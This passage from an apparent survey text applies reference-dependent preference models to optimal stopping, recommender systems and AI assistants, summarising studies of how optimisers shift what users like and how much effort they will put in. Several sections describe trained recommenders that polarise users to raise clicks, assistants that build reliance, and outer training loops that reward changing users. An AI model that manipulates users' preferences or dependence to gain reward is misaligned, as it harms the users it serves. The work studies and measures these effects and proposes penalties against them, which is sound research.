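In the examples above, a poor item or a run of poor offers eventually lowers the person's standard. Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren (2020), in *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents*, study a standard that can only rise. A person looking for a house or a job sees options one at a time and must accept or reject each for good. If she ends up with an option worth u after turning down one worth v, and v is higher, her utility is u − L(v − u). (The paper writes λ for L, but a value of zero there means no loss aversion.)

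Suppose L = 3 and there are two options. The first is worth 28. The second has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. The second is worth 100 on average, so a person without loss aversion would wait for it. A loss-averse person has a 90% chance of regretting that she turned down the 28, so she values waiting at only 100 − 0.9 × 3 × 28 = 24.4 and takes the first option.

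Without the first option she would have had the second, worth 100 on average, so adding the first made her worse off on average. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that adding an early option can cut the expected value of what she chooses by a factor of up to L + 1, while adding one at the end never reduces it. An agent who wants a quick sale could therefore benefit from showing a client a mediocre house first, even if the client knows exactly how she will feel later.

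A loss-averse person who sees options one at a time may do worse than someone who could see them all in advance, by a factor of up to L + 2, where L measures the strength of her loss aversion. If the options arrive in random order, this factor grows only with the logarithm of L. Most of the potential harm from strong loss aversion therefore depends on an unlucky or deliberately chosen order.

A standard that never falls also changes the advice for repeated sessions. In the earlier example with items of quality 1, 2 and 3, the person might compare each item with the best she has ever had, starting from a standard of 2. A first session in rising order is then worth 5.5, but every later session is worth 3 in any order. If the organiser replaces the item of quality 3 with a second item of quality 2, every session is worth 4. Her total enjoyment from the third session onwards is therefore higher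 if he never shows her the best item.

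## Solving the model when a recommender chooses what users see

A recommender system picks videos, articles or products for each user from a collection too large for her to browse. It controls what she sees next, but usually doesn't set prices or make promises. What she sees may change what she likes, so models of recommenders treat her preferences as the state that changes over time and the item shown as the optimiser's control input.

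The usual set-up describes each item by a vector x, which lists how much of each feature the item has. A second vector, π, lists how much the user values each feature. Her rating of an item is π·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the features are cooking and sport, and π = (0.8, 0.2). She rates a cooking video with x = (1, 0) at 0.8 and a sport video with x = (0, 1.5) at 0.3. The sport video's entry is 1.5 rather than 1 because it is more intense, so sport fans react to it more strongly.

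### What carries over from prices and habits

| Part of the model | Sellers | Recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser chooses | A price, a promise or a discount | The item shown |
| What moves | A reference point or habit stock | The preference vector |
| What the optimiser earns | Revenue | Clicks, ratings or watch time |
| What the optimiser observes | Its own prices and the resulting sales | Reactions to the items it chose to show |

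A preference vector is only partly like a reference point. Raising a reference point, which is a level on the same scale as the outcome, makes any given outcome feel worse, whereas moving a preference vector, which has a direction, towards an item makes that item more valuable to the user. Among the earlier models, the preference vector is most similar to a pleasant habit, such as exercise.

In most recommender models, users make no plans and react to each item by a fixed rule, so personal equilibrium does not apply and the recommender gains nothing from committing to a policy. A recommender also has to infer users' preferences from their behaviour, whereas a shop that knows how its customers form their reference price can calculate it from its own past prices.

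### Three rules for how tastes move

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, propose update rules for three effects known from psychology. The first is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Each item pulls the user's preferences part of the way towards it:

π_{t+1} = απ_t + (1 − α)x_t

This is the adaptive reference point with an item in place of an outcome. The paper writes γ for 1 − α. At α = 0.9, ten sport videos in a row would raise the example user's interest in sport from 0.2 to about 1.05 and lower her interest in cooking from 0.8 to 0.28. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a made-up product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

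Operant conditioning means that people turn towards whatever has rewarded them and away from whatever has punished them. Curmei and colleagues interpret reward as a pleasant surprise. If y_t is the user's rating of the current item and r_t is an average of her past ratings, with more weight on recent ones, the rule is

g_t = arctan(y_t − r_t)

π_{t+1} = π_t + (1 − α)|g_t|(sgn(g_t)x_t − π_t)

The arctangent limits the effect of extreme surprises, and sgn(g_t) is 1 for a good surprise, which moves the user's preferences towards the item, and −1 for a bad one, which moves them towards the item's opposite, −x_t. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the ratings in the other order, which contradicts the paper's description.) r_t is an adaptive reference point, but a gain or loss changes what the user will want later instead of how she feels now.

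With hedonic adaptation, her preferences drift back to a fixed baseline π̄:

π_{t+1} = π_t + (1 − α)(π̄ − π_t)

The item shown does not appear in this rule. The supporting experiments are too short to establish that tastes return to the same baseline after months of recommendations. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it, and students' happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days.

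Curmei and colleagues simulated users who follow these rules. With hedonic adaptation alone, users returned to their baseline whatever the recommender did. With mere exposure, a recommender that always showed the same item drew users' preferences to that item, and so did a greedy recommender, which always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. A recommender that chose at random left preferences scattered around the centre of the range.

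With conditioning, both the constant and the greedy recommender made preferences oscillate. The first good recommendation is a pleasant surprise, so the user likes the item more and the greedy recommender shows it again. Her reference point gradually catches up with her ratings, and the surprise disappears. A small random disappointment can then start a collapse, because her preference is already close to x and far from −x. Suppose x = 1, her preference is 0.9, and each surprise moves it a tenth of the way towards x if good or −x if bad. A good surprise raises her preference by 0.01, while a bad one lowers it by 0.19. Her next rating then falls short of a reference point that still reflects her earlier, higher ratings, so she is disappointed again. She ends up with almost no preference, and the cycle restarts once her reference point has fallen.

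The asymmetry looks like loss aversion, although the model has no loss-aversion parameter λ. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature. They treat the cycles as a prediction to check against a real platform's data, but they did not run that check. They also suggest that the cycles may reveal a weakness in their formula.

### Why it matters whether the baseline can move

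Suppose the illustrative user follows the mere-exposure rule with α = 0.9 and the recommender earns her rating. A myopic recommender compares her ratings of 0.8 for cooking and 0.3 for sport, and shows cooking. This makes her like cooking more, so it never switches. Showing only sport would earn less for the first four recommendations and more from the fifth onwards, as her rating of sport videos climbed towards 2.25. A recommender choosing between these two policies prefers sport when β is above 0.8.

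Now suppose her tastes follow hedonic adaptation alone, with a baseline of (0.8, 0.2). A sport video earns 0.3 however often the recommender shows it, so cooking is the better choice at every β. The recommender's patience makes no difference because what it does today doesn't affect how she will rate anything tomorrow.

If both effects operate, the recommender can shift the user's tastes, but they drift back towards her baseline once it stops. One simulation by Curmei and colleagues combines a 10% step towards the item with a 1% step towards the baseline. With those step sizes, showing the illustrative user sport videos indefinitely would raise her interest in sport to 1.38 instead of 1.5. If the recommender then stopped, the gap between her tastes and her baseline would halve about every 69 periods.

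If a user's baseline can move, part of the change a recommender makes to her tastes is permanent. Suppose that each period her tastes move 10% of the way towards her baseline, and her baseline moves 2% of the way towards her tastes. If the recommender pushes her tastes one unit away from the baseline and then leaves her alone, both settle one sixth of a unit from the original baseline.

A recommender could also lower the reference point in the conditioning rule by showing dull items for a while. A good item would then come as a pleasant surprise and attract the user more strongly. But the dull items would weaken her existing tastes, so the recommender would not always gain from this.

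A recommender that shifts users' tastes can look better to a platform that judges it by engagement and diversity. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender "with momentum", which shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preferences have just moved. In simulations, it did worse than a standard recommender for users with fixed tastes. For mere-exposure users, it achieved higher ratings and more varied content, because it kept moving them from one taste to the next.

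### When training rewards changing the user

Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour an auto-induced distributional shift. They distinguish between a recommender changing what its users click on and changing which people use it. The second has no counterpart in a model of one person. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by driving away the people whose clicks are hardest to predict.

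In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, showing a user an article in the top position increases interest in its topic among all users of that user's type. Users also come back more often the more they like what they see. The recommender learns only to predict the current click. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, like the one in their prisoner's dilemma test, that favoured the most accurate of 20 copies of the recommender.

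The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When accuracy was equal and above 60%, recommenders trained this way still caused more change. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the result concerns the training method's added effect. They also tried rotating the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their simpler tests but not in the news service.

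In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders whose objective explicitly includes future clicks. These recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. By their definition, such a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make had recommendations not affected users' later preferences.

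In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this greatly simplified assumption on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

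The recommender learned a three-phase policy. It first showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to infer what they liked, then mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and then mainly left-wing articles for the second half of the recommendations. It did the opposite for right-wing users and showed the centrist user centrist articles throughout. This policy can increase total clicks. Suppose eight opposing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's click rate to 75%. Showing those articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, but the other 22 recommendations gain 22 × 0.35 = 7.7.

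A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward in the simulation. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce a manipulative policy even when a harmless one would earn about as much reward. But roughly a third of the simpler recommender's random choices also came from the opposing side, so part of its reward may have come from accidentally polarising users.

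### Penalising the change

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists that past recommenders showed and the items users picked.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's changing preferences, using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices.
3. Use the network to simulate how those users would respond to the new recommender.
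4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, which are either the user's initial preferences or those she would develop if the recommender showed items at random.

The 2022 paper's method was tested on simulated users who adopt tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. These users therefore form expectations about what they will see, unlike those in Curmei and colleagues' model. Curmei and colleagues object that the 2022 paper never discusses whether this theory suits people using a recommender. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a patient recommender a reason to move users towards those tastes.

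In the table, each policy gets three scores for the items users chose. The first uses users' preferences at the time, and the other two use the safe preferences. The penalised policies maximise the sum of all three.

| Policy | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
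| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy earned the most engagement by creating tastes that it could satisfy. Its choices scored below zero when judged by the tastes users would otherwise have had. The penalty reversed this, although a policy trained to maximise these scores should do well on them. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-horizon policy lost 30% of its engagement under the penalty, which a company that earns its revenue from engagement might not accept.

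Those figures come from the simulated users' true preferences, which a real platform could not observe. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's estimates instead, the unpenalised long-horizon policy scored 2.05 on the last measure, although its true score was −1.09. The penalised policy still scored higher on the estimates. A platform could have used the network to choose between these two policies, but not to measure the harm the worse one would do.

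The choice of safe preferences also matters. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system judged by her initial preferences will keep giving her too little political news. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this objection to a related proposal. The random-item baseline allows tastes to develop, but a random feed is itself unusual. In 2024, Carroll and different co-authors considered which preferences should count.

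### When the best policy gives the user a rest

Repetition can also wear out a taste. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give every item its own stock of satiation, which grows each time the user gets the item and fades while she doesn't:

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)(S_t + c_t)

Here c_t is 1 if the recommender shows the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is b − mS_t, where b is how much the user enjoys the item when it is fresh and m measures how quickly she tires of it. (The paper writes γ for 1 − δ and λ for m.) The stock moves almost exactly like a habit stock, but satiation, unlike a harmful habit, makes her want less of the item, so the recommender gains by letting the stock run down.

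Suppose a favourite song has b = 10, m = 4 and δ = 0.5, and another song is always worth 6. A greedy recommender plays the favourite repeatedly and earns 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. The reward stays above 6, so the recommender never plays the other song, and its average reward falls towards 6. If it alternated the two, the favourite would be worth about 8.7 each time and the average would be 7.3. The reward in this model is the listener's enjoyment, so patience benefits both her and the recommender.

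Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal when all items have the same b, m and δ. This policy recommends the items in rotation, because the one she has gone longest without is always the most enjoyable. Planning ahead matters only when items differ, as in the example. The model can also include the option of recommending nothing, which becomes the best choice when she is tired of everything else.

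### Recent work on recommenders as controllers

Researchers increasingly treat recommendation as a problem in control theory, which studies how to steer systems that change over time. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model users who also influence one another, much as an external habit depends on other people's consumption. Their recommender is rewarded for engagement and penalised for polarisation and for moving opinions far from where they would have gone without it. The system settles down under certain conditions on the weights of these rewards and penalties, but it can become unstable if the reward for engagement is too large. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), restricts the form of the recommender's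 policy, which makes the best policy harder to find.

Some recommenders are designed to change the user. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes recommenders that guide a user through a series of choices towards a goal. The equations are much the same whether the goal is the user's or the platform's.

It is unclear how many deployed recommenders plan ahead. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) report in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most platforms predict which items a user will engage with and show the top-scoring ones, and that reinforcement learning remains largely experimental in production. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, cite work led by YouTube and Meta in which reinforcement learning brought significant real-world gains. Even if its recommender is myopic, a platform that tests several versions for months and keeps the one with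 the highest engagement might favour versions that change users. Such testing resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence from real users

In all the recommender studies described so far, the users whose preferences shifted were simulated. There is less evidence from real platforms, and it is less dramatic. Curmei and colleagues cite audits which found that recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own, and that real systems did not produce the strong polarisation that theoretical models predict.

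The most direct attempt to fit a habit model to platform data concerns short videos. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, used about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers and a second dataset of 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou. They adapted the quadratic utility function that economists use to study addiction:

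p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session, and p is the viewer's utility. A positive w means that earlier watching makes further watching more valuable, as reinforcement requires. The model uses ideas from rational addiction theory but includes only present utility, so it does not test whether viewers look ahead.

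Xu and colleagues found a positive w in both datasets and almost no such effect in data from a shopping site. They calculated that the "addiction phase" lasts 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second, after which viewers tire. The effect was close to zero among people who rarely watched and strongest among those who watched a moderate amount.

The estimates come from real viewers, but they don't establish that watching creates a craving. The viewers didn't report how much they enjoyed each video. Xu and colleagues instead constructed p by adding a predicted chance of clicking to the share of the video the viewer watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation. Free time could also make w positive even if earlier videos had no effect on the viewer, because someone with a free evening will have watched more already and be more willing to finish the next video.

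The formula also fits the story of craving followed by fatigue rather poorly. Xu and colleagues discount the weight by 90% with each successive video, so little can accumulate over a session. When w is positive, a larger T always raises utility. Only the term −½bC² can produce fatigue, and it depends on time spent on the current video, not the length of the session.

Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate the viewers, using the fitted formula as its reward. On the data from the 10,000 volunteers, it predicted total watch time per session with about 11% less error than a model trained with the next-best method. When they reordered the videos to mix categories and favour less popular ones, the simulated peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They recommend such reordering for teenagers, but no real viewer has seen the reordered feeds. They add that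 platforms could use the same model to schedule videos so that adults don't tire and keep watching.

### Why a recommender's own records are hard to learn from

A fixed taste can look like a growing one in a recommender's log. Suppose a user clicks on 20% of the cooking videos she sees in January and 50% in March. Seeing them may have made her like cooking more, or the recommender may have learned which ones suit her. Both explanations fit the log equally well, but they imply different outcomes if the recommender had shown her gardening videos instead.

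*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) shows that two models can divide a user's behaviour differently into stable tastes and responses to circumstances, yet predict exactly the same interactions. It calls this "preference entanglement". More data of the same kind won't show which model is right. Researchers can separate tastes from responses only if they rule out some models in advance and the data vary enough, and the result is only as reliable as their assumptions.

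The recommender adds to the difficulty because it decides which items users see, and so which responses are recorded. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that a missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that she never saw the item. Items near the top of a list also get more clicks regardless of merit. In Xu and colleagues' second dataset, nearly all of the Kuaishou users had seen nearly all of the 3,327 videos, which largely removes the ambiguity about missing clicks. But the data alone don't show how watching one video changes a user's response to the next.

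Click records also don't show why people clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article on national politics will probably appeal only to Alice. If Bob ignores it, a model of changing tastes might treat this as a loss of interest in politics, even though he was never interested in it.

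In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show that even when companies record everything, common practices lead their systems to ignore information that affected both what users saw and how they responded. Suppose an old recommender showed news mainly in the morning, when people click more on everything. A new model that ignores the time of day will overestimate how much people like news. Merkov and colleagues find that A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system, can also cause this problem, as can dividing a recommender into separately built parts.

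A wrong assumption about how people choose can cause as much trouble as problems in the data. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies models that try to separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position on the page. Earlier work had blamed these models' failures on the recommender that collected the data, but this paper traces them mainly to misspecified models and a flawed simulation. Carroll and colleagues' method also depends on an assumed choice rule. It still worked well in simulation when the rule was somewhat wrong. They also found that a bad rule predicts clicks less accurately, so a platform has some way to detect the error.

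Experiments can make what a user sees independent of her tastes. Liu and colleagues' algorithm shows people an item repeatedly to learn how quickly they tire of it, which reduces their enjoyment somewhat. Testing a recommender that might manipulate people is more troubling, because the test itself could manipulate them. A safer option is to give some users randomly chosen items and compare how their tastes develop, but the trial must last long enough for slow changes to appear, and many people would stop using such a feed before then.

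## Modelling an AI assistant that changes how hard work feels

A recommender chooses what a person sees, whereas an AI assistant can do part of her work for her. If it regularly finishes in one minute what used to take her ten, she may come to think of one minute as normal, and ten minutes of her own effort may then feel like a loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that chatbots may affect people this way. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants.

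### What happened when the assistant disappeared

In the first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems online. A randomly chosen 191 had an assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and they did the last three alone. The other 163 worked alone throughout. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

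The table shows how people did on the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had assistant / never had it | Skipped: had assistant / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has a selection problem, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the assisted group, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. Excluding the same share of both groups would have removed about 44 more people from the assisted group. If those 44 people solved none of the last three problems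 and skipped about half of them, the rest of the assisted group did as well as the control group. The first experiment alone therefore can't establish that the assistant did any harm.

The second experiment fixed this. All 667 recruits began with three easy problems and no help. The researchers used these problems to decide whom to exclude, and excluded similar shares of the two groups (12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions the group had already seen, and removed it before the last three problems. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant (P = 0.019). The gap in skip rates, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant (P = 0.239).

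Liu and colleagues suspect that the average hides differences in how people used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

But people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't randomised. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Both groups had worked alone, so the assistant can hardly explain the gap. More likely, people who chose not to use it were better at fractions or more motivated, in ways that three easy problems did not detect.

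In the third experiment, 201 recruits answered five reading comprehension questions with or without the assistant and then three alone. The two groups differed significantly in both solving (P = 0.007) and skipping (P = 0.008). This is the clearest evidence of reduced persistence, although the researchers counted any answer within five seconds as a skip, so the skipping figure includes quick guesses.

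Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes at most, and participants took the test immediately after losing access to the assistant. Nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it grows or fades with months of use.

### Three possible explanations

Liu and colleagues propose that people's reference point for how long a task should take may fall, which makes unaided work feel harder. They compare this to hedonic adaptation and note that it would reinforce itself, because each task a person hands over makes the next one less appealing to do alone.

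They also propose that people lose knowledge of their own ability. Someone learns what she can do by struggling with problems, and she doesn't learn this when an assistant removes the struggle. She may then skip a problem she could have solved, because she doubts that she can.

Both mechanisms could operate at once. The experiments recorded answers and skips, but not how long people thought a problem should take or how likely they thought they were to solve it. The skipping is therefore consistent with a shifted reference point, but it isn't evidence for that mechanism over the other.

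Lost practice is a simpler explanation. A person who has copied 11 answers may find the last three problems harder, and skip more of them, because she has practised less than someone who worked out all 11. Liu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, assistance takes away chances to practise.

### A reference point for effort

The following illustration formalises the proposal about effort. A task takes a person 10 minutes alone and is worth 14 to her. Each minute of work costs her 1, and each minute above her reference point r costs an extra 0.6. If a task takes m minutes, its felt cost is

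m + 0.6 × max(0, m − r)

Her reference point starts at 10. With the assistant, each task takes one minute, and she keeps 70% of her old reference point each time:

r_{t+1} = 0.7r_t + 0.3 × 1

| Assisted tasks so far | Reference point (minutes) | Felt cost of working alone | Does she do the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 7.3 | 11.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.4 | 12.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.1 | 13.5 | Yes |
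| 4 | 3.2 | 14.1 | No |

After the fourth assisted task she gives up, although she is as able as before and the task takes no longer. If skipping a task leaves her reference point where it is, she will also give up on the next one. If a teacher instead makes her finish one task alone, her reference point rises to 5.2 and the felt effort of the next task falls to 12.9, so she does that one willingly.

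The result depends on the parameter values. If she kept 90% of her old reference point each time, she would give up only after the 13th assisted task, so a session with 12 would not visibly affect her persistence. If the task were worth more than 15.4, she would never give up, because the felt cost cannot rise above that.

### How an assistant produces the shift without aiming at it

Suppose a company trains the assistant to maximise the user's rating of each answer, and she rates an answer by the value of the task minus how hard the remaining work feels. A full answer leaves one minute of work and earns a rating of 13. A hint leaves five minutes and earns 9 at first, and less once her reference point has fallen below 5. The full answer earns the higher rating whatever her reference point is, so the assistant always gives it. The shift in her reference point is a by-product, like the loss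 of trust that follows clickbait, because it does not affect the rating of a full answer and the assistant gains no rating by causing it.

An assistant that gave only hints would never make her give up. Her reference point would fall towards five minutes, and the felt cost of working alone would never exceed 13. In this illustration, she never gives up if the help leaves her at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds of work. The people who asked for hints in the second experiment fit this pattern, though they may have been more persistent to begin with. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later unaided scores. A version designed to guide students instead of answering for them did less damage.

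The shift benefits the assistant's owner if the owner charges for access. At the start, she gets 14 − 10 = 4 from working alone and 13 with the assistant, so she would pay up to 9 for its help. After four assisted tasks, she would give up without it and get nothing, so she would pay up to 13, even though the assistant is no better than before.

Whether an optimiser would give up anything today for that later gain depends on its patience, as with a seller building a habit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which an adviser rewarded for approval in each round gains from building reliance only if it is patient enough.

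### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing how much effort people make without changing what they learn about themselves, and the reverse. Everyone would take a pretest, work through a set of problems with an assistant that gives full answers, and then work alone. The researchers would randomise two things independently:

1. **Effort.** Half the participants get each answer at once. The other half first have to count zeros in a table, the dull task from the Bonn experiment, for about as long as the problem would take them alone. They work as long as they would have without an assistant, but they learn nothing about fractions or about how good they are at them.
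2. **Information.** Just before the assistant disappears, half the participants learn how often people with the same pretest score, who had the same kind of help, solved the remaining problems in a pilot study. This tells them what they can probably do without giving them any practice.

| Explanation | Effect of counting zeros | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted reference point for effort | Less skipping | None |
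| Lost knowledge of one's ability | None | Less skipping among people who had underestimated themselves |
| Lost practice | None | None |

The researchers should also ask people, before each of the last problems, how long it ought to take and how likely they are to solve it. If the reference point has shifted, people who got instant answers should name shorter times. If they have lost knowledge of their ability, they should predict their chances less accurately than people who worked alone.

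Counting zeros could go wrong in two ways. It might tire people, which would increase skipping and hide the effect, so everyone should rest before the last problems. People might also have separate standards for counting and for fractions, in which case counting would not keep their standard for fractions high.

The skip rates in the second experiment differed by 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% level, researchers would need two groups of about 1,050 people each.

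Warning people when the assistant will be unavailable could reveal whether their reference point comes from expectations or past experience. Participants in the original experiments knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. If the reference point comes from expectations, people who know exactly when they will have to work alone should expect ten minutes of work, and those ten minutes should feel no harder than usual. If it comes from past experience, the warning should make no difference.

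### When the assistant should hold back

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model an assistant that sometimes stays silent for a different reason: people stop listening to advice they don't need. Their example is a driver who gets a collision warning every day when she parks in her own garage. She learns to ignore the warnings, including the ones that matter.

In the model, a person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. Alone, she gets every familiar decision right but only 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but she follows it only with a certain probability, which Steyvers and Mayer call her engagement. It changes after each decision:

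- If she gets advice and would have been right without it, her engagement falls by 30%.
- If advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake after ignoring advice or without any, her engagement moves 30% of the way towards 1.
- If she is right without advice, it stays the same.

Suppose she starts fully engaged and gets advice on five familiar decisions in a row. Her engagement falls to 17%, so her chance of getting the next unfamiliar decision right is 42%, even with advice. If the assistant had stayed silent, that chance would have been 100%. A myopic assistant has no reason to stay silent, because advice never makes the current decision worse.

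The assistant can't observe engagement, so it must infer it from the decisions she makes. Steyvers and Mayer compute an approximately optimal policy for an assistant that also takes later decisions into account. Under this policy, the assistant advises on unfamiliar decisions and stays silent on familiar ones. In a simulation of 100 decisions, 91% were correct under this policy, compared with 85% under constant advice and 77% without advice. The advantage over constant advice was smaller in their wider comparison, at 87% against 84%. It disappeared when people got only 80% of familiar decisions right on their own, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

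They have not tested the model on people. It assumes that a person can tell whether she would have been right without advice, which may be hard if she sees the answer before she has thought about the problem. If Liu and colleagues are right about self-knowledge, heavy use of an assistant would make this even harder.

The assistant's behaviour also depends on its objective. Under these rules, silence never lowers engagement and raises it whenever she makes a mistake, so an assistant rewarded only for engagement would never give advice. Steyvers and Mayer avoid this result by rewarding correct decisions.

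Their policy wouldn't protect the person in the effort illustration. It assumes her unaided ability never changes, so it answers every unfamiliar problem in full, and those are the problems she would learn most from doing herself. To keep her willing to work alone, the assistant would have to leave her some tasks it could usefully do. With the numbers above, she keeps going indefinitely if it helps with every second task. If it helps with two tasks out of three, she gives up at the third task she has to do alone.

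### When the recommendation is the reference point

Advice can also change what a person counts as a loss, even before she follows any of it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a professional, such as a doctor or a judge, who compares the result of her decision with what would have happened if she had followed the algorithm's recommendation.

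Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a test. Testing a healthy patient costs 1 and failing to test a sick one costs 4, so she should skip the test if the chance of illness is 20% or less. Now suppose the algorithm recommends testing. If she skips the test and the patient is sick, she is 4 worse off than if she had followed the recommendation, which she feels as a loss. If the patient is healthy, she has saved 1, which she feels as a gain. When losses weigh twice as much as gains, she skips the test only if the chance of illness is 11% or less. If the algorithm instead recommends skipping the test, she skips it at any chance up to 33%.

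A recommendation should affect her decision by giving her information about the patient. But these thresholds apply to the chance of illness she calculates after using that information, so the change in them is a distortion. She follows the algorithm too often and makes too little use of what she alone knows, such as how the patient looked in the consulting room. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation when the reference effect is strong and the algorithm has much less information than the professional.

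Unlike the standard for effort, this reference point forms before she acts on the current case, so even a designer who cares only about today's decision has a reason to account for it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if one recommendation distorts decisions more than the other, the algorithm should usually give that recommendation less often. The algorithm can also answer "don't know" in borderline cases.

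Some algorithms report a risk score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may still read a high score as advice to test. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the chance of illness is the average of two signals, one seen by the doctor and one by the algorithm, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and losses count double, their formulas give these error rates:

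| What the doctor sees | Share of decisions that are mistakes |
|---|---|
| Every score | 36.4% |
| Only scores below 37.5% or above 62.5% | 34.4% |
| No scores | 37.5% |

Withholding the middle half of the scores improves her decisions, because those scores carry little information but still push her towards one action. If she were not loss-averse, she would make mistakes in 33.3% of cases with every score and 33.9% with the middle ones withheld, so showing her every score would be better.

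A doctor may follow an algorithm too closely because she is loss-averse, or because she fears a lawsuit if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess show that both motives produce the same behaviour. They also cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. That may be a reference effect or ordinary anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In either case, asking for the doctor's view first might reduce the distortion without withholding any information.

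### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

The experiments on fractions and reading lasted minutes, but the one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lasted four weeks. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", and randomly assigned each participant to one. The warmer versions produced jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user.

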